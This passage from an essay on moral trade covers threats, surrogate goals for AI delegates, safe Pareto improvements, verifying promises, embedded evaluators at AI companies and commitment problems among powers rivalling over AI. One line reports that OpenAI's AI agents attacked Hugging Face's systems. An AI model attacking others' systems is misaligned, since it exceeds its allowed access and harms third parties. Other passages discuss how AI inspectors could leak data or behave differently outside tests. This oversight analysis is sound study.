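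MacAskill's best guess is that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is around 5 to 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future, by which he means one at the 99.99th percentile of what he thinks possible. The estimate is an average over many possible futures, so it could reflect a small chance of a wonderful future or the near certainty of a mediocre one. His earlier estimate was below 1 percent. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade raised it to nearly 10 percent, and closer analysis then lowered it a little.

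The estimate covers moral error, concentrated power and everything else that might go wrong, so it does not isolate the loss from threats, and it may leave out much of that loss. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill argues that the figure is comfortably above 1 percent "when putting s-risks to the side (a big caveat!)". S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, which executed threats could cause. He does not make clear whether the 5 to 10 percent estimate also excludes them.

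### Starting a bad practice in order to be paid to stop

Ord raises a milder version of the problem, in which a man who gives animals no moral weight might start eating meat so that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Insurance can similarly make people careless about risks that someone else will pay for. Ord accepts that such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts that they would make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they strongly believed the offers were making things worse.

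This reply works well for a single large buyer. If a charity pays 1,000 people to give up meat and the offer tempts 200 vegetarians to start eating it, there are still 800 fewer meat eaters, and the charity can withdraw the offer if it starts to create more meat eaters than it removes. Many small buyers acting separately are less likely to notice such a change, because each sees the person she paid give up meat but not the strangers who started eating it after hearing about the money. And if Alice has already committed herself, Bob cannot stop her by refusing to make offers.

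*Counterfactual Trust*, a blog post, describes a case that could be either trade or extortion. A man proposes to extend his house, which would spoil his neighbour's ocean view, and the neighbour can pay him not to. If he really wants the extension but values it less than the neighbour values the view, the payment makes both better off. If he proposed it only to get the money, the neighbour pays and gains nothing. The post suggests that societies prohibit such deals because the neighbour can't easily find out which is true.

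Advanced technology might make threats even harder to distinguish from genuine offers to trade. Forethought warns that some groups could modify themselves so that they would produce what others abhor unless they received more resources. Such a group would be telling the truth about what it would do without those resources.

### Refusing to pay, and outlawing threats

If Alice knows that Bob will never give in, she has nothing to gain by threatening him. Bob can deter her even if he sometimes gives in. By threatening, she gives up a deal worth 0.5 for a chance at 0.7, and she ends up with 0.2 if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Threatening him is better for her on average than the deal only if he gives in more than 60 percent of the time.

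But Alice has to learn of Bob's policy and believe it before she commits. If she commits first, or thinks he is bluffing, both may keep their word and end up at 0.2 and −0.2. She may also accept a loss with Bob to frighten other groups. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, adds that a policy of refusal makes threateners worse off, so they may punish groups that adopt it, by harming what those groups care about, to discourage the rest. He doesn't consider this decisive, and strict refusal may still be worthwhile. Bob would also need a reliable way to tell threats from hard bargains, or he would turn down trades that would benefit him.

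Legal systems already punish extortion, and many let people escape contracts they signed under duress. MacAskill points out that these laws don't cover every case. Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money by saying he will be sad without it, even if the thought of his sadness distresses her. Threats between groups with different moral views will often involve acts that only one side thinks wrong. A legislature could ban the mistreatment of animals, but then Alice's group would lose a practice it considers harmless, and every other group would want its own ban. It could instead ban the practice only when people use it as leverage, but then courts would have to judge motives, such as why someone wanted to extend his house.

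Forethought doubts that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably stopped such threats, or that such a system would last. The figures above suggest they might accept one if they are evenly matched. Two such powers that threaten each other expect 0.42 each, so both would gain from a ban that raised this to 0.5. If only Alice can make a damaging threat, she expects 0.65 without the ban, so she has good reason to vote against it.

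### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to accept that threats will happen and try to make them harmless. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with preventing suffering, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann was the first to publish the idea. For example, someone who fears death threats could come to care at least as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A blackmailer could then threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody would die if he carried out the threat.

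People can't easily change what they care about, but they may be able to choose what an AI delegate cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob tells his delegate to treat a threat from Alice to burn her own money as seriously as a threat to spend the same amount harming what he values.

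In the running example, Alice would threaten to burn 0.1 of her resources, and the delegate would react as if this would leave Bob at −0.2. Alice still gets 0.7 in a deal and Bob 0.3, but if talks fail, Bob now keeps his default of 0.3. If one negotiation in ten fails, he therefore expects 0.3, up from 0.25, while Alice still expects 0.65 and has no reason to object. Bob does not recover the extra 0.2 he would have had in a deal without threats. Baumann says that surrogate goals do nothing about resources lost to extortion.

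Baumann also suggests a surrogate goal whose violation would do good. Bob's delegate might want to stop Alice from making a large gift to Oxfam, so if she carried out her threat, she would help the poor. Baumann considers this version especially fragile. The delegate would have to oppose such gifts only when they were made as threats, or it would spend its time obstructing charity.

Even the simpler version requires the delegate to keep treating a harmless act as a disaster. Once the surrogate goal is in place, Bob loses nothing when the delegate refuses Alice's demand, so he would like it to refuse more often. If Alice expects that, she will go back to threatening the animals. The surrogate goal therefore works only if she believes that the delegate really has it and will keep it. Baumann hopes that a threatener might one day check this by running a faithful simulation of the delegate.

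The two threats must also be about equally attractive to Alice. If burning money would be worse for her than cruelty to the animals, she will prefer cruelty, and if it would be better for her, Bob will face more threats than before. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers a threatener who alone knows how bad each act would be for her, for instance for her reputation. Bob then can't reliably match the two threats. Even if he could, Alice would be indifferent between them and might still choose the animals. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the delegate somewhat less willing to give in to the original threat. But a threatener who doesn't understand the scheme might make that threat anyway, and would then be more likely to be refused and to carry it out.

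Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the alternative version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. A model succeeds to the extent that it gives in to the second threat as often as it would normally give in to the first.

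Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked much less well than either further training on examples or splitting the task into three separate requests. In the split version, the model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten scenario. The last request left out the original, so the model could not take the threat less seriously for being harmless. Splitting the task also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

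The experiment used models that are now old, and it worked only after the researchers adjusted their prompts. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless ones. The experiment also covered only the target's side, so it did not test whether a threatener would choose to burn money when it could do real harm.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called safe Pareto improvements in 2022. These are agreements that leave every party at least as well off, no matter how the conflict would have gone without them. The parties therefore don't have to resolve their disagreement about who would have won, which often prevents a settlement.

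*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can dare or swerve. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin over who gives way. They can instead agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" privately, reveal their papers together, and then let binding commitments determine what they actually do.

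| What the drivers choose | Scores in the original game | Scores when they play on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

The improvement is possible because the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0 if the first dares or swerves. The second driver would never concede without an agreement, since swerving always gives them more, but they can agree to it if the first driver shares the 8. When the first paper reads "dare" and the second "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first gives them 3 of the 8, leaving them with 5 and 3. When both papers read "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2.

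Every score on paper is half the original score plus 2.5, so the strategy doesn't change. In both games, a driver who wants the highest expected score should dare only if the chance of the other swerving is above five in six. The driver who would have won before still wins, but a clash does less damage.

All this depends on the parties playing the new game as they would have played the old one, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states as a formal assumption. This assumption is reasonable for AI delegates that maximise expected scores. But a human leader who would never risk −9 might risk −2, and so dare more often. The parties also need to make binding joint commitments.

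*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses a different method, called renegotiation. Each party's program keeps its usual strategy, however tough, but if those strategies would lead to a wasteful conflict, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both.

Some games allow no improvement of the kind the paper describes. Without the option of conceding, the drivers' scores add up to 6, the most the pair can get, in each of the three outcomes where they avoid a crash. Raising one driver's score in any of these outcomes would lower the other's, so the scores of 5, 3 and 1 must stay the same. A rescaling that leaves two different scores unchanged leaves every score unchanged, including the −9 for a crash.

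Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by having the drivers sell a third party a contract whose value depends on what they write on their papers. This makes an improvement possible in almost any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed. Two companies could probably find a buyer, but two powers that together controlled most of the world's resources might struggle to find one rich enough to take the bet and independent enough for both to trust.

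## Checking that promises are kept and that they changed anything

Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the poor because she believes that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he would still be eating it without her offer. If either belief is false, she gets nothing in return. Ord distinguishes factual trust, which is confidence that the other party is doing what it promised, from counterfactual trust, which is confidence that it would not have done so anyway. He considers a lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Ordinary trade also requires both kinds, but they are usually easier to establish there.

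### Receipts, inspections and deposits

When someone buys apples from a neighbour, they can inspect the apples, the neighbour can inspect the banknote, and the exchange is over in a minute. Victoria can't easily check Paul's half of the deal, because it goes on for years, mostly at meals she doesn't attend. Some moral trades are easier to check. Two politicians who trade votes on two bills have to trust each other only until both have voted.

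At the end of the tax year, Victoria can show Paul a receipt from her charity, which has little reason to lie to him. Paul has no similar way to show her that he hasn't eaten meat. Proving that you did something once is generally easier than proving that you never did it anywhere. This is a problem for rival powers, since much of what they would want from each other is restraint, such as not building weapons.

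A swapped vote is a single act, but an honest swap partner can't check it because the ballot is secret. The same secrecy prevents people who bribe or bully voters from checking whether they got what they wanted.

Ord describes a deal as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if nobody can check that the promises are kept. Each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If the parties can check on each other and call off the deal, a party that cheats risks losing the deal's future benefits. Each then has a reason to keep its promise, as long as it expects the deal to last long enough.

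They can also arrange penalties. No court would force Paul to eat lentils, just as no court forces an actor to make a film he signed up for, but it can make the actor pay for breaking the contract. Ord suggests that each party put money in escrow, which means that a third party holds it and the depositor forfeits it by breaking the deal. Suppose cheating is worth *g* to Paul, Victoria's chance of catching him is *p*, and he would then lose a deposit of *D*. If he cheats, he gains *g* and expects to lose *pD*, so the deposit deters him when

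*pD* ≥ *g*

If cheating is worth $500 and Victoria has a 10 percent chance of catching him, the deposit must be at least $5,000. If she could catch him half the time, $1,000 would be enough. With a swapped vote, her chance of catching him is close to zero, so no realistic deposit would work.

Large deposits are hard on honest people when checks make mistakes. Suppose Victoria's check would also wrongly show an honest Paul to be cheating 2 percent of the time. Cheating then raises his risk of losing the deposit by only 8 percentage points, so the deposit has to be $6,250. An honest Paul would lose an average of $125 to false alarms, and he will refuse the deal unless it is worth more than that to him. The forfeited money also shouldn't go to Victoria, because she would then profit from accusing him.

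Deposits are much less useful to rival powers. If a power could win half of all the resources within reach by cheating, and inspectors would catch the cheating half the time, the deposit would have to equal all the resources within reach. Even if inspectors were certain to catch the cheating, the deposit would have to be as large as the gain from it, and whoever held the deposit would have to be strong enough to keep it.

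Friends and shopkeepers rarely need any of this. Ord points out that the police would be unlikely to help if a greengrocer kept a dollar of your change, and that greengrocers stay honest mostly because of custom. He hopes similar customs might develop around moral trade if enough people did it.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose Paul keeps his promise perfectly, but might have given up meat without it. Let *v* be the value of his concession in Victoria's view, *c* the price she pays for it in the same units, and *q* the chance that he would have made it anyway. Without a deal she expects *qv*, and with a deal she gets *v* − *c*. The deal is therefore worth its price only if

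(1 − *q*)*v* > *c*

If *v* is 100 and *c* is 40, *q* must be below 0.6 for her to gain. Her gain falls from 60 when *q* is zero to 10 when *q* is 0.5. Paul has to make the same calculation about her donations.

Neither of them can easily find out what *q* is. Paul may feel sure he wasn't about to become a vegetarian this year, but he can't be so sure about later years. Ord adds that it would be especially hard to tell if people knew Paul was interested in moral trade and many such trades were about vegetarianism, because someone else might then have paid him.

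This hardly matters in a shop. Nobody buying milk worries that the shop would otherwise have given it away, as the blogger Jeff Kaufman notes in *Counterfactual Trust*. It matters more between friends, who often want to help each other anyway, and Ord suspects that this is one reason friends find trading awkward. But friends are also more likely to believe each other's honest guesses about what they would have done without the trade. Hostile powers need not worry that the other side would have helped out of affection, but they have no reason to believe what the other side says about its plans.

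Contracts can't solve the problem. A court can find out what Paul ate, but it can't observe what he would have eaten without the deal. If he signed a statement that he had no plans to give up meat, Victoria would have almost no chance of proving it false, so a deposit wouldn't help either.

Long deals with regular checks help with factual trust, but Ord notes that it is harder to predict what someone would have been doing many years later without the deal. Suppose Paul has a 10 percent chance each year of giving up meat for good on his own. The chance that he would have done so is 41 percent by the fifth year and 61 percent by the ninth. If each meatless year is worth 100 to Victoria and costs her 40, she should stop paying in the ninth year, even if Paul has never broken his promise. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in deals that last about a year, between friends or people known for their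 good character.

Charities raise the same problem when they claim to save a life for a certain sum. Kaufman points out that this is a claim about what would happen without the donation, and that charities have an incentive to make the sum look small. Someone else might have funded the work anyway. He thinks good evaluators can mostly deal with this by tracking how much more money each charity can use.

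He also points out that donations to a compromise charity can displace other donations. When Rebecca and Christopher give $2,000 to Oxfam, other donors may decide that Oxfam needs less from them and spend their money elsewhere. If one of those donors gives it to a gun control campaign, Rebecca has indirectly funded the cause she was trying to counteract.

A large buyer can estimate *q* by experiment, as Coppock did by leaving some would-be vote swappers unmatched. Two rival powers can't do this, because there is only one of each and so no control group. The other side may also break its promise. If *r* is the chance that it acts as promised under the deal, the condition becomes (*r* − *q*)*v* > *c*. Coppock's small survey put *r* − *q* at about 0.32, so a deal was worth less than a third as much as one with a partner who was certain to keep the promise and would never have acted without the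 deal.

### Why parties misstate how much they care

Paul has a reason to hide that he was thinking of giving up meat and to exaggerate how much he would miss it. Pelc warns that each side in a moral trade may misrepresent its beliefs as well as break its promises.

Suppose Paul would give up meat in return for a donation of at least $200, and Victoria would donate up to $800. If both are honest and they choose the midpoint, she donates $500. If Paul claims he needs $600, the midpoint rises to $700, which he prefers. But Victoria has the opposite incentive, and may claim she can't donate more than $500. Paul's stated minimum is then higher than Victoria's stated maximum, so they may walk away from a deal that both want.

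In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can fully overcome this problem. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know only what an item is worth to themselves, and neither knows in advance whether the buyer values it more. If taking part is voluntary and nobody outside subsidises the trade, no procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

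In the standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers two thirds of the true value plus 8.3, and the seller asks for two thirds of the true cost plus 25. A seller with a cost of 40 therefore asks for 51.7. A buyer with a value of 60 offers only 48.3, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 20 in total. If the buyer's value were 70, the offer would be 55 and the sale would go through.

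With these strategies, the buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. They miss 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable, so the two sides still capture about 84 percent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better in this example.

An outside subsidy could recover the rest. The funder could pay the seller whatever the buyer says the item is worth and charge the buyer what the seller says it costs. Neither party's statement would affect the price it faces, so neither would have a reason to lie. But the funder would have to cover the difference on every sale. A foundation might do this for Victoria and Paul, but two powers that own most of the world are unlikely to find anyone to do it for them.

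The best moral trades may give neither side a reason to lie about the price it would accept. If everyone knows that Paul's minimum is below $300 and Victoria's maximum is above $400, they can fix the price at $350, and neither gains by lying. Trades between people who are nearly indifferent to each other's causes often have a wide gap like this. Two powers that want the same things will have a narrower gap, and if they fail to agree, they may fight. If they have many issues to settle, they could limit exaggeration by letting each side mark only a tenth of the issues as vital.

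Moral scruples might also reduce the loss. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) models buyers and sellers who give some weight to how they would fare if the other party used the same strategy as they do. They choose their strategies before they learn who will buy and who will sell. When every trade is worthwhile, any such weight, however small, rules out the equilibria in which the parties fail to trade. Altruism has to be fairly strong to have the same effect.

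This is encouraging for honest traders, but it doesn't contradict the 1983 theorem. Only one side in Rivero-Wildemauwe's model has private information, and the result requires every trade to be worthwhile. If some trades would do more harm than good, a slight scruple isn't enough. The parties must also think as if they might end up in either role, although a power with the stronger army already knows which role it has.

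### What AI could add

AI could make inspection cheaper. An AI delegate could go through years of receipts, shipping records or satellite images that no human would have time to examine. In the escrow formula, raising the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent cuts the necessary deposit by four fifths. But a cheat could also use AI to forge receipts or plan around the inspections.

AI might also allow inspections that reveal only whether a party is complying. An inspector who visits a military site to count missiles learns where they are and how they are guarded, and can't forget it. Two powers could instead build an AI inspector together, let it examine everything on the site but report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then erase it.

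The power that owns the site would have to be sure that the system had no hidden way to send out more than it should, and the other power would have to be sure that nobody on the site had tampered with the system or shown it false data. Repeated questions could also reveal secrets, since the answers to ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any whole number from 1 to 1,000. Both powers would also need to know that the system would behave on the site as it had in tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested.

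AI might help more with counterfactual trust, because contracts can do so little to establish it. An AI system with access to Paul's messages and shopping records could estimate the chance that he would have given up meat on his own. Victoria could test such estimates by having the system make them for people who received no offer, then seeing what those people did. An estimate of whether a government would have built a new weapon would be much harder to test, because there are few similar cases.

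Paul could refuse to let the system see his records. If people with nothing to hide usually agreed, his refusal would suggest he had been planning to give up meat, though he might just value his privacy. He could also prepare for the examination by continuing to buy steak and never mentioning his doubts. A reliable way to read an AI delegate's real goals would be more useful because it would also weaken the incentive to exaggerate. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies only while the parties' values are private.

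For now, both the AI inspector and the forecasts of what someone would have done remain ideas.

### Verifying agreements about AI

Rival powers might want to trade promises about AI, such as each agreeing not to train systems above a certain size. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how countries could check such promises. They conclude that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. They are therefore hopeful that countries with enough political will could verify an ambitious agreement.

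This is good news about the technology, but a rival will be most reluctant to give physical access. Inspectors checking whether a data centre's owner is keeping its promise might also learn how to build better AI. A method that revealed only whether the owner was complying would be most valuable here, but it is among the hardest to build.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, finds that researchers have proposed many methods but that it is largely unclear how to combine them. The aim is for each method to cover another's weak points without creating new ones. If three methods each catch a violation half the time and work independently, at least one will catch it seven times out of eight. If all three depend on the same sensor and the violator has tampered with it, they may all miss it. The study also finds that researchers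 have yet to examine many practical questions in detail, which makes it hard to judge what is feasible.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

A more limited kind of inspection has already begun. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. This followed news that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

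The companies then had to decide what the evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5 because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also prevent rivals from relying on a single inspector who could compare them.

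Ten days later, Anthropic gave employee-level access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic.

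| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, broadly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
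| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide on any request to see more, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research also has the right to explain the limits of its work. These rights matter because readers might otherwise mistake a gap in a report for a finding of no problems.

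Critics doubt that this is enough. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised, and the evaluators' own description of their access supports him.

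Inspectors also depend on insiders who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Even if the company is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

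Money can compromise inspectors too. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce, by contrast, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs and the use of equipment and office space.

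An earlier METR project at Anthropic shows how much a reader may have to take on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing that evidence could show other developers how to go faster. He also said the project had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it.

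This resembles the AI inspector that reports only whether a party complied, except that the inspectors are human and the public has to take their word. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Counting missiles may give a simple yes or no, but judging how fast AI research is speeding up requires an argument, and a rival can't assess that argument without the evidence.

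METR can find out what Anthropic and OpenAI are doing, but not whether either would have given evaluators access without the other's example. Altman made his promise in response to Amodei's, which suggests some influence. But OpenAI was also under pressure over the Hugging Face attack, had worked with outside evaluators for years, and presented its programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord.

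## Keeping a deal when power shifts

A deal between two rival powers might fail even if each could see everything the other did. Each side has to want to keep its promise when it falls due, and by then one of them may be much stronger than when it signed. Better information can even make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned what Hitler wanted, because it lost hope that any concession it could accept would satisfy him.

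### What repetition can do

Victoria has a reason to keep giving if Paul will go back to eating meat when she stops. Game theorists model this as a repeated game between two parties. In each round, a party gets R if both keep the deal, and T if it cheats while the other keeps it. After a betrayal, the deal collapses for good and each party gets P in every later round. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. A party has a low δ if it is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.

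Keeping the deal for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ), which is one large payoff followed by many small ones. Keeping the deal is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the threshold is 0.5, which most parties would easily meet. If one betrayal could win 50 instead of 5, the threshold rises to about 0.96. A party with a δ of 0.9 would then gain 59 by cheating and only 30 by keeping the deal. Even a perfectly patient party would cheat if it thought the relationship had more than about a 4 percent chance of ending each round anyway.

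The parties can lower the threshold by dividing a large exchange into small ones. If two powers each give up a tenth of their missiles at a time, neither can gain much from a single betrayal. This works only if no single step puts one side at the other's mercy.

### When one betrayal could settle everything

A power could gain far more from a decisive lead in AI than from any ordinary betrayal. Companies already use AI to help build better AI. If each improvement speeds up the next, a power that secretly broke an agreement to go slowly might turn a lead of a few months into one that its rival could never close. It might then disable the rival's weapons, or grow until those weapons no longer mattered. The rival might instead catch up by stealing or copying the leader's methods, but a fair chance of winning is enough to tempt a power to cheat.

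A victory like that also removes the punishment for cheating. The formula assumes that the victim survives to retaliate, which is why the cheater gets only 1 in each later round. If the cheater instead gets 5 in every round because nobody is left to resist, cheating beats a steady 3 for any value of δ. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would rather live in peace than have an open gunfight, but without a sheriff neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone, because a dead victim can't retaliate in a later round.

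A smaller advantage from striking first can also rule out peace. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the resources two equal powers are fighting over, and that whichever attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning the rest. Attacking first is worth 0.65 × 0.8, or 0.52, of the original resources to each side. No division gives both sides 0.52, so at least one will be tempted to attack. If the attacker's chance were 60 percent, attacking would be worth 0.48 and an even split could hold.

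*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post, applies Fearon's paper to superintelligence and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops it. Fearon is more cautious about blaming war on the advantage of striking first. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about that advantage, but he finds none who reasoned that one side would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks such advantages more often narrow the range of workable deals, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. Today's nuclear powers also have weapons that could survive a first strike, which should restrain them as long as AI doesn't make those weapons easy to find or disable.

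### The party that is about to grow stronger

The powers may face the same difficulty even if striking first brings no advantage. Suppose one power has a 20 percent chance of winning a war today but will have a 70 percent chance once its new AI systems are ready. War again destroys a fifth of the resources, and the winner takes the rest for good. The table shows the share of the original resources each power would have from then on.

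| Outcome | Rising power | Declining power |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| A permanent split that both prefer to war now | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Peace after the shift | At least 0.56 | At most 0.44 |

Both would do better with the permanent split than with a war today. But once the rising power has its new systems, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, from fighting, so it will no longer settle for 0.30. The declining power knows this, so it fights now for an expected 0.64 rather than wait for a peace that will leave it with 0.44 at most.

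The rising power could offer everything it has until the shift comes, but if the shift is close, that period is too short to make up for the declining power's permanent loss. Patience helped sustain the repeated deal, but here it makes the problem worse, because a patient declining power cares more about the 0.44 it will be left with and less about what it gets before the shift.

For patient powers, Powell's general condition for war in this situation is

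Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of resources that war destroys. In the example, 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.4, which exceeds 0.2. If war destroyed half of everything, the left side would fall to 0.25 and the right side would rise to 0.5, and the powers could keep the peace. AI weapons that promised a quick victory with little damage would therefore make preventive war more tempting.

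In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even though neither side misunderstands or hates the other. His example is Russia and Austria-Hungary before 1914. Russia might have liked to avert an attack by promising not to press its claims in the Balkans so hard that it endangered the Austrian empire. But a stronger Russia would have pressed them that hard anyway, and Austria would have had to give way, so the promise was hardly worth making. Fearon thinks this fear probably made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

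A trade can itself shift power between the parties. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused partly because it feared he would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. A group that exchanges its computing power for a promise to preserve forests takes a similar risk, since its partner can use the computing power to become strong enough to ignore the promise.

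Dividing the transfer into small steps helps with this problem too. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states never fight as long as small concessions produce only small changes in power. But the stronger state keeps demanding as much as it can without provoking its weaker rival to fight, and each concession makes the next demand harder to resist.

The rising power can also give up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to reduce the rivals' incentive to attack. A power with a lead in AI could share its chips or models, if the rival could check that it was not keeping better ones. Sharing the models would also give the rival any dangerous abilities the models had.

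Power can shift within a group as well as between groups. Powell models a ruling faction that takes most of its state's resources while it holds office. Suppose two states are equally strong, and war would again destroy a fifth of the resources they dispute. One state's rulers get 80 percent of their state's share if they stay in office and 20 percent if they lose office. They have an even chance of staying in office under peace, but are sure to stay if they fight and win. War is worth 32 percent of the disputed resources to them, so they will accept peace only if their state gets at least 64 percent. The other state can expect 40 percent from fighting, so it will concede no more than 60 percent. The two fail to agree, even though an even split would be better for both states than war.

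### The Missouri Compromise

In 1820 the US Congress settled a dispute over whether slavery could spread west. It agreed to admit Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free state, and it banned slavery in the rest of the land bought from France in 1803 that lay north of latitude 36°30′. Many northerners objected to slavery on moral grounds, while slaveholders mainly wanted to protect their property and their power in Congress, so this was at best a mixed moral trade. The enslaved people, whose lives it affected most, had no say in it.

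The South got Missouri almost at once, while much of what the North got was a promise about land few American settlers had reached. Over the next three decades the North's population grew faster, which increased its majority in the House of Representatives. In the Senate, where every state has two seats, Congress kept the sides roughly equal by admitting slave and free states in turn. This ended in 1850, when California entered as a free state without a slave state to balance it.

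By 1854 settlers wanted to move into Kansas and Nebraska, where the Missouri Compromise banned slavery. Southern senators refused to organise the territories with the ban in place. Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois, who needed their votes, agreed to repeal it and let the settlers decide about slavery themselves. Armed supporters of both sides went to Kansas and fought, and the Civil War began in 1861.

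The side that was losing power broke the deal while it still had enough votes. This fits the theory only loosely, because a northern senator led the repeal and had his own reasons, including plans for a railway. The compromise was also an ordinary law, so a later Congress could repeal it. It had the same weakness as the debt-for-nature swaps, in that one side delivered at the start and the other over many years. It would have been better if both sides had given something up at each stage, so that neither had already received its share when the balance of power changed.

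### Whether a consequentialist would keep the bargain

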